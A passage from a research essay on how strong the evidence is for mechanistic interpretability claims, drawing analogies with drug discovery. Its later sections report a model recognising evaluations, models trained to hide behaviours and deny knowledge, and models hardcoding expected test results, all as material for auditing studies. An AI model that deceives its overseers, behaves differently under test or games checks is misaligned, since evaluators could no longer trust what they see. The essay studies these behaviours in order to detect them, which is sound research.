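The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. Accuracy was low when the test prompts used different names from the training prompts, so the maps had probably memorised details of the names. This is a strong reason to test on new names, and it fits the view of Geiger and colleagues that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about which maps to allow.

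The problem remains even if the maps must be linear. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Parasite Features* how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that changes the output. They demonstrated this with an invented grammar rule in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". There is no reason to expect Pythia-1b to follow this rule, but a rotation combined with a linear adjustment of two coordinates still produced swaps in which the subject's gender controlled the verb.

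A more plausible algorithm produced the same kind of result. To add 27 and 64, a network might record that the units digits sum to more than 9 and carry a one. If so, swapping in the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a map for Llama-3.1-8B that made such swaps work. They then removed the two dimensions that the map used, and accuracy on ordinary additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points.

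The small drop is inconclusive because other components might have compensated. The stronger evidence is that the same kind of map could use the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no ordinary method of addition would require. High interchange accuracy therefore showed that the map could connect the carry information to the answer, but not that the network itself makes this connection.

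This suggests a control like the random labels that Hewitt and Liang used for probes. Researchers can fit the same kind of map to a rule that the network is unlikely to implement, and compare its score with that of the proposed algorithm. The proposed algorithm gains support only if it scores clearly better on new inputs.

### Natural values and large pushes

A drug can bind to a receptor without producing a response, so pharmacologists distinguish binding from effect. Patching is an intervention that tests for effect. It replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another and measures the output. The nearest equivalent to binding is an activation that differs between the prompts, which a probe can detect. If swapping that activation doesn't change the output, the component resembles a drug that binds without producing a response.

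Patching a whole component usually gives better evidence than steering about how a network normally works. As Geiger and colleagues note, interchange interventions use only values that a component takes on actual inputs. Later layers have learned to process such values. Strong steering vectors, like the very long ones that Shih and colleagues examined, may have no natural counterpart. Like patching, genetic evidence for drug targets relies on natural variation, in this case variants that people already carry. Whether this makes patching results more predictive is untested.

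The advantage shrinks when the researcher swaps only one direction. In the copying network, activations always have the form $(x, 0, x)$. Patching along the illusory direction gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and patching along the good one gives $(1, 0, 5)$. Neither could occur on a real input, even though each projection came from a real input. Swapping a whole component avoids this problem but can still create a combination of components that no prompt would produce. If the two prompts are very different, the resulting activations may be less natural than those produced by a small steering push.

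Checking that the patched activation looks normal is not enough either. A map that joins unrelated directions can produce an activation that the network also produces on other prompts. With the invented grammar rule, swapping in the value from the "woman" prompt could give the "man" prompt an activation typical of a plural subject. Later layers would then choose "are", as they normally do for plurals, even though the network would never have derived a plural from the word "woman".

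## Replication across prompts, methods and models

Most patching, ablation and steering results come from one set of prompts and one trained model. Repeating the experiment with other prompts and models can show whether the result holds more widely. When biologists repeated many published cancer experiments, they often found much weaker effects.

### Replication in cancer research

The drug companies Bayer and Amgen tried to replicate promising findings that could have led to new treatments. Bayer succeeded with 25% and Amgen with 11%, according to *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021). The companies released very little about the failed studies or their own methods, so outsiders could not work out what had gone wrong.

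In the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, reviewers approved each protocol before the experiment began. The team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. Missing information was one obstacle. Errington, Denis and colleagues found in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021) that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments.

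The 50 experiments covered 158 effects. Where the original papers had reported a positive effect, the median effect size in the replications was 85% smaller. Only 43% of these replications found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, while the team would have expected about 87% if the original results were accurate. About 79% met the more lenient standard of an effect in the same direction, significant or not, but half would meet it by chance even if none of the effects were real.

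Selection probably explains some of the shrinkage. If researchers publish mainly the experiments that gave strong results, the published effects include some good luck that a repeat won't have. The same should happen in interpretability when a researcher tests every layer, reports the one with the largest effect and doesn't measure it again on new prompts.

Errington and colleagues point out that a finding can replicate and still be wrong, because every repeat may share the original flaw. For example, Settleman and colleagues recount that many studies of MELK relied on the inhibitor OTS167, which also worked on cancer cells without MELK.

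### Four kinds of replication

*Making sense of replications* (Nosek and Errington, 2017) defines replication as independently repeating a study's methodology and obtaining the same results, but adds that it is hard to say what counts as the same methodology or results. In interpretability, "replication" can refer to at least four kinds of experiment, which test different rival explanations. The training seed in the table's last row is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights.

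| What changes | Rival explanation tested | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: same code, prompts and model | The result came from a reporting mistake, an unstated choice or variation between runs | The code may make the same error every time |
| The prompts | The result depends on particular examples or wording | The method may mislead on every prompt |
| The method | The result is a side effect of one method's assumptions | Both methods may share an assumption, or the model may be unusual |
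| The model or its training seed | The result is an accident of one training run | The method may mislead in every model |

### Rerunning the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that evaluates interpretability research by running its code as well as reading the report. The agent's checklist includes whether the code runs, whether a fresh run gives the same numbers and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The team applied the agent to 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and only ten by people.

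More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but this figure doesn't estimate how many published papers are irreproducible, because most of the projects were not human-written, a single failed item counted as a failure, and the items included redundant code. The agent also checked each project three times, and an item failed overall if it failed any check. If a sound item had a 5% chance of failing by mistake in each check, it would have a 14% chance of failing overall.

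The failures varied in severity. An AI agent studying how a model predicts acronyms got a correlation of 0.66 when it evaluated its circuit, but an undisclosed limit in its code restricted the evaluation to the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. The circuits from the two runs overlapped, so the error affected the correlation more than the finding. Another AI agent concluded that its results strongly supported the indirect object circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the network's performance. One human-written project lacked the code for its probes and robustness tests, and another included a notebook that would not open.

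Three of the paper's authors checked the same projects by hand, with one person per project. The agent identified 67 of the 87 failures they found, plus 51 they had missed. Its verdicts agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% for versions of the agent that could not run the code and had to rely on reading.

### New prompts

Many circuit claims come from automated searches, which score every connection in a network by its average effect over a set of prompts and keep the connections with the highest scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated such searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the sets of connections in two circuits, the index is

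$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or about 0.56.

That was the average index when the researchers resampled the prompts, drawing a set of the same size at random from the original, with some prompts repeated and others left out. The average was 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. Rewording the prompts mattered less than resampling them, which seems odd, but one reason may be that a resampled set omits about 37% of the original prompts and so contains less information. The averages also cover different tasks, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement.

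The effect of a single connection also varies between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured it by exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. With a fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces a standard deviation of half the mean to a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But connections near the cut-off can still enter or leave the circuit, which may account for much of the instability.

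They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. A fixed threshold is harder for small circuits to meet. If two circuits have six connections each and share five of them, their index is 5/7, or about 0.71.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used a better approximation to make circuits more stable under resampling, but the circuits still varied with the wording of the prompt. They derived a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts that tested subject–verb agreement in various sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups. In one case, the researchers tried to promote plural verbs on one prompt by patching a circuit they had found on another, but the model favoured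 singular verbs instead.

This may be compatible with the index of 0.80 for paraphrases, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Such an average can stay stable even if the circuits for individual templates differ.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can express a task in countless templates. But a network might carry out the same steps through different connections, so low overlap between the circuits found on different templates doesn't alone show that the network uses different algorithms. Researchers can still limit a claim to named templates, then test it on templates they didn't use to find the circuit.

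### A second method

A second method adds the most evidence when it would fail for different reasons from the first, as CRISPR and RNA interference usually do. Variants of one search method share most of their assumptions, but even they can disagree. Méloux and colleagues searched Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for a circuit that predicts a later year than the one in the prompt, and varied how the search combined scores and replaced activations. One setting gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10, and the two shared three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The difference in size exaggerates the disagreement, since the index could not have exceeded 10/28, or about 0.36. The circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts, so testing only how well each circuit reproduced those answers would have given almost no basis for choosing between them.

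Methods can also appear to disagree because they measure different things. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied a model of fruit fly vision whose wiring follows the fly's own. The model has only 604 types of connection, few enough to intervene on each one. Dhawan measured the effect of replacing each connection's signal with an average, then compared these effects with a fast approximation. The rank correlation was 0.13 when the approximation assumed that the signal was replaced with zero, and 0.87 when it assumed the same average. Two results therefore conflict only if they concern the same kind of ablation.

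### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

Retraining an SAE with a new seed tests whether its features depend on the random starting point, but it leaves the language model and the SAE's assumptions unchanged. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

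Removing stable features from the reconstructed activations damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. On a GPT-2 with random weights, SAE features could still get high label scores, but few of them were stable, so the stability test revealed a problem that label scores can miss.

The unstable features still captured some structure that the SAEs shared. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional space with three perpendicular directions, and another uses $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ and two directions perpendicular to it. That vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of the original directions, so it doesn't count as a match, even though both sets span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also captured those of other SAEs. They reproduced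 the effect in artificial data by placing 20 of 100 true features in a shared plane. The features the SAEs learned for this plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while those for the other 80 almost always did.

A reproducible subspace is a weaker finding than a reproducible feature, though. The unstable features in GPT-2 effectively filled 59% to 65% of the available dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about the same share of a typical direction's squared length.

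A feature can also recur across seeds even if the network never uses it as a unit. The combined "blue square" feature in the earlier example would lower the training penalty whatever the seed, so it could reappear in every SAE.

### Another training run or model

Before testing a finding in another model, researchers need to decide what should carry over. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

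- function: they do the same job
- position: they occupy similar places, such as the middle layers
- development: they appear at a similar point in training
- relation: they interact with other components in similar ways
- configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights

Trott tested when heads that attend to the previous token develop and where they appear, using Pythia models of four sizes with nine seeds per size. This attention pattern emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes, though it emerged earlier and was stronger in larger models. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the pattern's strength.

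The heads' positions were much less consistent. There is no reason to expect a head's number within its layer to match across models, because swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the network's output. Trott measured only where the heads attended, which does not establish that they have the same function in each model.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed heads that seem to help distinguish the senses of ambiguous words through the training of nine Pythia-14M models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that the layers containing such heads varied between seeds. They also describe a 2024 study by Tigges and others that followed circuits through training and across model sizes. The general mechanism stayed the same, but the neurons changed considerably. Biderman, Khan and colleagues conclude that a claim about a single numbered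 neuron may describe only an implementation detail.

Hu and colleagues likewise recommend looking for what stays the same across seeds and model sizes, even if this means describing the mechanism more abstractly. But a more abstract claim is easier to replicate partly because it rules out less. "Some late head copies the remaining name" will be true of more models than a claim about how several specific heads interact. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the claim's wording and its test before they examine the new models.

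A result can hold up when rerun on one model and still fail on a separately trained version of it. Dhawan repeated each intervention in the fly model three times, and the ranking of connections barely changed (rank correlation of at least 0.98). Dhawan also searched each of the model's 50 separately trained versions for a small set of cell types that would keep that version's motion-sensing cells properly tuned. The search met its criterion in only 25 of them, so a researcher with only one version would have been as likely to report failure as success.

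### Training runs as a natural experiment

Variation between training runs can be useful evidence. If some runs develop a component and others don't, researchers can check whether the two groups behave differently on new data.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could learn either of two rules from the training data. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. The string `())(` satisfies only the counting rule, because its third symbol has nothing to close. The training data contained no such strings, so both rules gave perfect accuracy on it, and only tests on new strings could show which rule a model had learned.

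The researchers tried to predict whether a model would apply the nesting rule to new strings from how it processed familiar ones. They call a position a violation if the string up to that point has more closing than opening parentheses. Some models had attention heads that reliably distinguished violations from other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head applied the nesting rule to most new strings, and 68% of all the models that did so had such a head. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn statements into questions. A similar test predicted whether a model would move the main clause's auxiliary verb or the first one, and the corresponding figures were 76% and 85%.

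The 96% means little without the rate among models that lack the head, just as the success rate of drug programmes with genetic support must be compared with the rate among those without it. If 90 of the 180 models followed the nesting rule, these percentages imply that 25% of models without the head followed it, giving a relative success of 3.9. If 150 followed it, the rate without the head would be 65% and the relative success 1.5.

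The comparison with genetic evidence has limits. A random seed is independent of the researcher's choice of training settings, much as inherited variants are independent of diet and smoking. But a genetic variant is present from conception, whereas an attention head develops during training alongside the behaviour it might explain. Mendelian randomisation also requires the variant to affect the outcome only through the factor being studied. A seed does not meet this condition for a head, because it influences every weight in the network.

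Training settings can also create a misleading correlation. The one-layer models never developed these heads and never learned the nesting rule, so including them would have strengthened the association even if the heads had no effect. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, also affected which rule the models learned. Li and colleagues found the association separately in two-layer and three-layer models, and report that attention patterns improved predictions beyond the settings alone. Other structures might still develop together with the heads, just as a GWAS variant may lie in a region with several genes.

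Ablation showed that some of the heads did not support the rule they predicted. The researchers forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removed the patterns. Models with heads that consistently attended to violations then got worse at applying the nesting rule to new strings. But models with a more common type of head, which attended to violations or avoided them depending on the last symbol, got better. Ablating heads one at a time gave the same result. In the question experiment, ablating the predictive heads hardly changed the models' behaviour.

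Testing only on familiar strings would have missed this, because the ablation reduced accuracy there by 0.6% on average. The effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24).

Biderman and colleagues cite this study among several that they say confirmed a link between a mechanism and its associated behaviour. But the link was predictive, like the one between MELK levels and prognosis, and for the more common type of head the causal effect was in the opposite direction. They also describe a stronger design from 2024, in which Chen and others changed when a language model developed internal syntactic structure and confirmed that this structure led to a later jump in grammatical ability. Because the researchers controlled the timing, the result doesn't depend on chance differences between runs.

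A natural experiment also needs a component that varies and enough runs to compare. Previous-token attention developed in much the same way in every Pythia seed, so its presence can't distinguish one run from another. Nine seeds are also very few. If four of nine models have a component and four show a behaviour, the two groups would match exactly by chance once in 126 times. A researcher who screened 126 irrelevant components, each present in four models, would expect one perfect match. Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be extremely expensive. Varying only the seed of a later training stage would cost less, but could provide evidence only about components that differ because of that stage.

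## Which outcomes the evidence should predict

Interpretability has no recorded outcome like drug approval. A paper usually ends with a test that its authors chose, and no regulator later rules on whether the explanation was right. Researchers therefore have to decide what the evidence should predict before they can rank it. The table compares four candidate outcomes, and a wrong explanation could pass any of them.

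| Possible outcome | What success shows | How a wrong explanation could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| An intervention works on new data | The effect extends beyond the inputs used to find it | The intervention acts by a route the model doesn't normally use |
| A prediction about unseen behaviour comes true | The finding carries information about how the model generalises | The component develops alongside the real cause |
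| An auditor finds a planted flaw | The tool helped someone reach a known answer | The auditor can find the flaw without understanding its mechanism |
| A method beats a simple baseline on a practical task | The method is worth using for that task | A useful method doesn't need a correct explanation |

A drug can also be approved when the explanation of how it works is wrong, as would happen if OTS167 succeeded in trials. But approval has the advantage of being different from the evidence that developers use to choose a target. If interpretability researchers used ablation on one set of prompts as the evidence and ablation on another set as the outcome, ablation would seem to predict success very well, partly because any side effect of the method would occur in both tests.

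For causal claims, the best of the four is probably a prediction about unseen behaviour, provided that it concerns an intervention and that rival explanations predict something else. Without interventions, some attention heads in the parentheses experiment would have counted as a success because they predicted which rule a model would follow, even though they worked against that rule.

### Predictive validity

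Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, use "decision tool" for anything that scores drug candidates before human trials, including cell assays, animal models and the judgement of a committee. A tool's predictive validity is the correlation between its scores and the candidates' usefulness in people:

$$\rho = \mathrm{Corr}(S, U)$$

Here $S$ is the score and $U$ is the clinical utility, across a wide range of candidates and not only those that pass.

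Small differences in this correlation matter a lot when good candidates are rare. Scannell and colleagues consider a case where 1 in 1,000 candidates would help patients. With a correlation of 0.95, a company that tests about 200 candidates and picks the highest scorer has a 20% chance of picking a good one. Testing 600 raises the chance to 45%. With a correlation of 0.5, the highest scorer among 2,500 candidates has less than a 5% chance of being good. Antibiotic discovery fits this pattern. Researchers who tested a few hundred compounds in living animals around 1930 had more success than companies that screened about ten million compounds against isolated targets in the late 1990s.

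Automatic labelling of sparse autoencoder features resembles a cheap drug screen. It covers tens of thousands of features but barely distinguishes trained networks from networks with random weights.

Drug developers can rarely measure predictive validity directly, because the candidates a tool rejects never reach patients and nobody learns how many would have worked. Scannell and colleagues suggest calibrating a tool on drugs whose effects in people are already known. They also want developers to state a tool's domain of validity, the conditions under which its scores are likely to be predictive. For decades, for example, cancer researchers tested drugs on fast-growing cell lines. The drugs they found worked well against fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but had limited use against most others.

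Interpretability researchers are better placed than drug developers because they can ablate the components that a probe ranked last as easily as those it ranked first, which shows what the probe missed. They can also calibrate a tool on artificial activations whose true features they know.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested three of the scores that researchers use to compare SAEs. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, then correlated each score with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones.

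Sparse probing tests whether a handful of features can identify a concept. Its correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs could be expected to learn. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether ablating a few features damages the probe for one concept more than the probes for related concepts. Its correlation was −0.03 at the standard setting.

Spurious correlation removal tests whether ablating SAE features removes a bias that a probe has learned. The correlation between its scores and SAE quality was 0.65 when Chanin ablated 10 features and −0.64 when he ablated 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse with 500 ablated. Even with 10 ablated, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When he varied the artificial data, the correlation at the standard setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90.

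Both unreliable scores involve ablation, whereas sparse probing is purely correlational. An intervention therefore doesn't make a score valid by itself, especially if the researcher reads the result from a probe instead of the model's output. But Chanin's ranking might not hold for real activations. Results varied widely between versions of the artificial data, which is a reason to doubt that any single calibration will transfer.

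### HDL cholesterol as a surrogate endpoint

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because it changes sooner. Researchers testing heart drugs can measure cholesterol within weeks, but counting heart attacks takes years. LDL cholesterol has been a good surrogate, as the PCSK9 drugs illustrate. HDL cholesterol looked equally promising, because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks.

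Several companies developed drugs that raise HDL by blocking a protein called CETP. In 2006, Pfizer stopped a trial of the first, torcetrapib, in about 15,000 patients. The drug had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%, but 93 patients taking it had died, compared with 59 in the control group. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so this trial alone didn't show that raising HDL was useless. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about a third and evacetrapib more than doubled it, but neither reduced heart attacks or strokes. A fourth drug, anacetrapib, reduced major coronary events by 9%, but it also lowered other forms of cholesterol by enough to explain the benefit.

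Genetic evidence also suggested that raising HDL does not prevent heart attacks. In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant of the gene *LIPG* that raises HDL and has little effect on other blood fats. If HDL protected the heart as the population data suggested, carriers should have had about a 13% lower risk of heart attack. Their risk was about the same as everyone else's, with an odds ratio of 0.99. The study was published too late to inform torcetrapib's development, but years before evacetrapib's results.

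The case for the drugs was that they raise HDL and that people with higher HDL have fewer heart attacks. Both claims were true, but it didn't follow that the drugs would prevent heart attacks. Interpretability researchers make the same inference when they change a probe's score and assume that the related behaviour will change too. In the speech recognition experiment, the behaviour didn't change.

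### Proxy tasks and practical value

In December 2025, Neel Nanda announced that the mechanistic interpretability team he leads at Google DeepMind had given up on near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he proposes judging research by proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that track a goal researchers can't test yet.

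His main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour when its developer, Anthropic, tested it, but had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference in activations between prompts that described a test and prompts that described a real user. They subtracted this vector while the model ran, which seemed to stop it from treating the evaluation as a test. They did not need a detailed account of how the model recognises tests to do this.

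Nanda also says that his team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve measures such as how well SAEs reconstruct activations, and that he doesn't think he learned much from it. The team learned more when it tried to use SAEs for specific tasks. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had expected, but linear probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

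Other groups have reached similar conclusions about known concepts. Chanin cites a study in which ordinary logistic regression beat probes built on SAE features when data were scarce, when labels contained errors and when the test data differed from the training data. He also cites another in which prompting and mean-difference vectors steered better than SAE features.

Like the comparisons between steering and prompting, these results are better evidence about which tool to use than about mechanism.

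Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, make a broader case for practical tests. They call a finding actionable if it guides a decision outside interpretability research, and they grade it by how precisely the action is specified and how well it has been tested. They object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve", and want prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. They don't expect all research to have immediate applications.

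Some of their other criteria are more directly relevant to causal claims. An intervention on the identified component should change the target behaviour as predicted and leave unrelated behaviour alone, and the finding should hold for other seeds and models. Orgad and colleagues argue that applications also provide evidence that a finding reflects real model behaviour, but an application does so only if it would have failed had the finding been wrong.

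Joshi and colleagues make this objection to the pragmatic view. They argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite the SAE probes that did poorly on shifted data. The training data had not determined which features should generalise, so good results on familiar data did not show whether the probes would generalise.

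In the Sonnet example, suppose the model starts to misbehave after researchers subtract the test-awareness vector. It may have stopped believing that it is in a test, in which case the researchers are seeing how it would act with real users. Or the vector may also affect how willing the model is to misbehave, in which case the researchers have created the problem themselves. Both explanations predict more misbehaviour in the evaluation, but researchers could separate them by subtracting the same vector in conversations that the model already treats as real. If the subtraction changes only the model's belief about testing, its behaviour there should hardly change.

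Researchers cannot list every explanation that would fail elsewhere, so they cannot fully meet the condition that Joshi and colleagues set. The condition is still a practical way to choose between proxy tasks. A task on which two named explanations predict different results is more informative than one on which they agree, even if the second task looks more like a real application.

### Audits with planted flaws

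In an auditing exercise, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then test whether an auditor can find it. Unlike most interpretability experiments, the exercise has a correct answer that the researchers set in advance.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One family, for example, gave advice suited to a woman but would not admit to knowing the user's gender. The best methods for uncovering this knowledge were black-box methods, which used only the model's inputs and outputs. The most effective was prefilling, in which the person auditing the model writes the start of its reply and lets it continue. White-box methods, which read the model's activations, also raised the auditor's success rate consistently, but by less. These included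 SAEs and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into predicted words.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to confess it. The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

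With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool was again black-box and raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many openings of raw text, which the target continued outside the usual chat format. SAEs gave little benefit overall, and steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models produced false confessions.

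SAEs did help in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with SAE features. With three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. On models that hardcoded the expected test results instead of solving programming problems, the SAE correctly showed features for competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

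Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool provides relevant evidence but doesn't help the agent using it. This gap may explain why SAEs did better in the earlier exercise, where the auditor already knew what kind of secret to look for and, in the gender task, only had to choose between two answers. Nanda considers SAEs good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but their usefulness for this may also depend on whether the investigator can recognise a useful hint.

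The way researchers plant a flaw also affects the results. The best tool reached 86.6% on models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confession. On models that learned it from example conversations and received the stronger training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, so these flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.

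Audits are therefore a good outcome for comparing tools, within a stated range of models and investigators. They are less suitable for testing causal claims, because the people who planted the flaw know what behaviour they trained but not which components produce it. An auditor may name the behaviour correctly but explain it wrongly, and comparing the auditor's answer with the planted flaw wouldn't reveal the mistake. To check the explanation, researchers need a network whose mechanism they know, such as a tiny transformer with weights derived from a known program.

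### The missing study

Interpretability lacks a study that collects many causal claims, records the evidence for each, tests them all against the same outcome and calculates relative success. Joshi and colleagues have done something like the first step by annotating 186 claims from 50 papers. They found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. A study of outcomes would need to fix the wording of each claim, including the component, behaviour, inputs and predicted effect, before testing it.

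Comparisons of published claims, like comparisons of drug data, can be confounded because teams that collect stronger evidence may also be more careful in other ways or study easier behaviours. A better study would run every kind of experiment on each of a large set of proposed components. A second team, unaware of the results, would then test predictions about new situations. For each method, the researchers would compare the claims it supported with those it didn't. Drug developers could never afford to take every rejected target into trials, but testing a rejected component takes no more work than testing a promising one.

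The main obstacle is the number of claims. Suppose 100 claims have some kind of evidence and 100 don't, and that 20 of the first group and 10 of the second succeed. Relative success is 2.0. The standard error of its logarithm is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{20} - \frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{10} - \frac{1}{100}} \approx 0.36$$

The 95% interval runs from $2.0 \times e^{-1.96 \times 0.36}$ to $2.0 \times e^{1.96 \times 0.36}$, or about 0.99 to 4.05. The data would be compatible with anything from no benefit to a fourfold one. If the true success rates were 20% and 10%, a study of this size would detect the difference only about half the time.

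To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, each group needs approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln RS)^2} \left( \frac{1 - p_1}{p_1} + \frac{1 - p_2}{p_2} \right)$$

claims, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates with and without the evidence and $RS = p_1/p_2$.

| Success with the evidence | Success without it | Relative success | Claims needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2.0 | about 210 |
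| 15% | 10% | 1.5 | about 700 |
| 40% | 20% | 2.0 | about 90 |

The last row suggests choosing an outcome that a fair share of claims can achieve, because the study would have to be much larger if almost every claim failed.

These numbers also assume that the claims are independent. If they came in groups of four from the same model and task, with a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes within a group, the required sample would grow by a factor of $1 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.6$, from about 210 to 340. *AuditBench* has the same problem. Each tool had 896 runs, but these covered only 14 behaviours, so the results are much less certain for new behaviours than they would be if the runs were independent.

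Ranking two kinds of evidence takes even more data. Suppose claims succeed 10% of the time without either kind, 20% with one and 30% with the other, giving relative success rates of 2.0 and 3.0. If researchers measured these relative rates on separate sets of claims, they would need about 1,160 claims with the evidence and 1,160 without it in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting that the second rate is higher.

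## A graded hierarchy of evidence for interpretability claims

Until someone links evidence to outcomes, researchers can grade a claim by which rival explanations its evidence rules out. Two audits of published papers suggest that such grades would be useful.

### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues rated the method and the wording of each of the 186 claims they examined on Pearl's three levels, which are, from lowest to highest, association, intervention and counterfactual. Linear probing counted as association, while steering, ablation and patching counted as intervention. Wording such as "encodes" or "the circuit" counted as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher level than its method. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, and 23 of those had a gap of two levels, as when a probing result is reported as "the model encodes X".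 The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere in the papers, so a lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and classified the claims. People defined the levels, reviewed the worked examples and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers, which found that 84% of those claims needed no correction. Seven models then classified all 186 claims again from identical instructions, and the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus found gaps in 42% this time. All seven models agreed about whether there was a gap for only 48% of the claims. The uncertainty in the share with a gap is much wider than the 47% to 54% range that Joshi and colleagues suggest, because their range reflects only the choice of whether to treat phrases like "the circuit" as mere names.

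The result also depends on how the codebook classifies each word. It counts "encodes" as counterfactual, but a checklist for authors in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. A probing paper that used the word would pass the checklist but have a two-level gap in the audit. The codebook also treats "necessary" as an overstatement of an ablation result, although rerunning the network can establish necessity for a given input and replacement value.

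A finding can be correct even when there is a gap between the paper's wording and its methods. One paper in the audit claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, and several groups have since replicated its results. The wording matched the methods best in papers whose verbs described what a method achieved rather than what the model does internally.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers include a section devoted to identification assumptions. Two people coded 30 papers, and neither found one. But they read only titles, abstracts and basic metadata, which would rarely reveal such a section, so their result is weak evidence that these sections are missing. In a smaller audit, a single coder searched the main text of ten papers and also found no dedicated section, though six discussed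 some assumptions.

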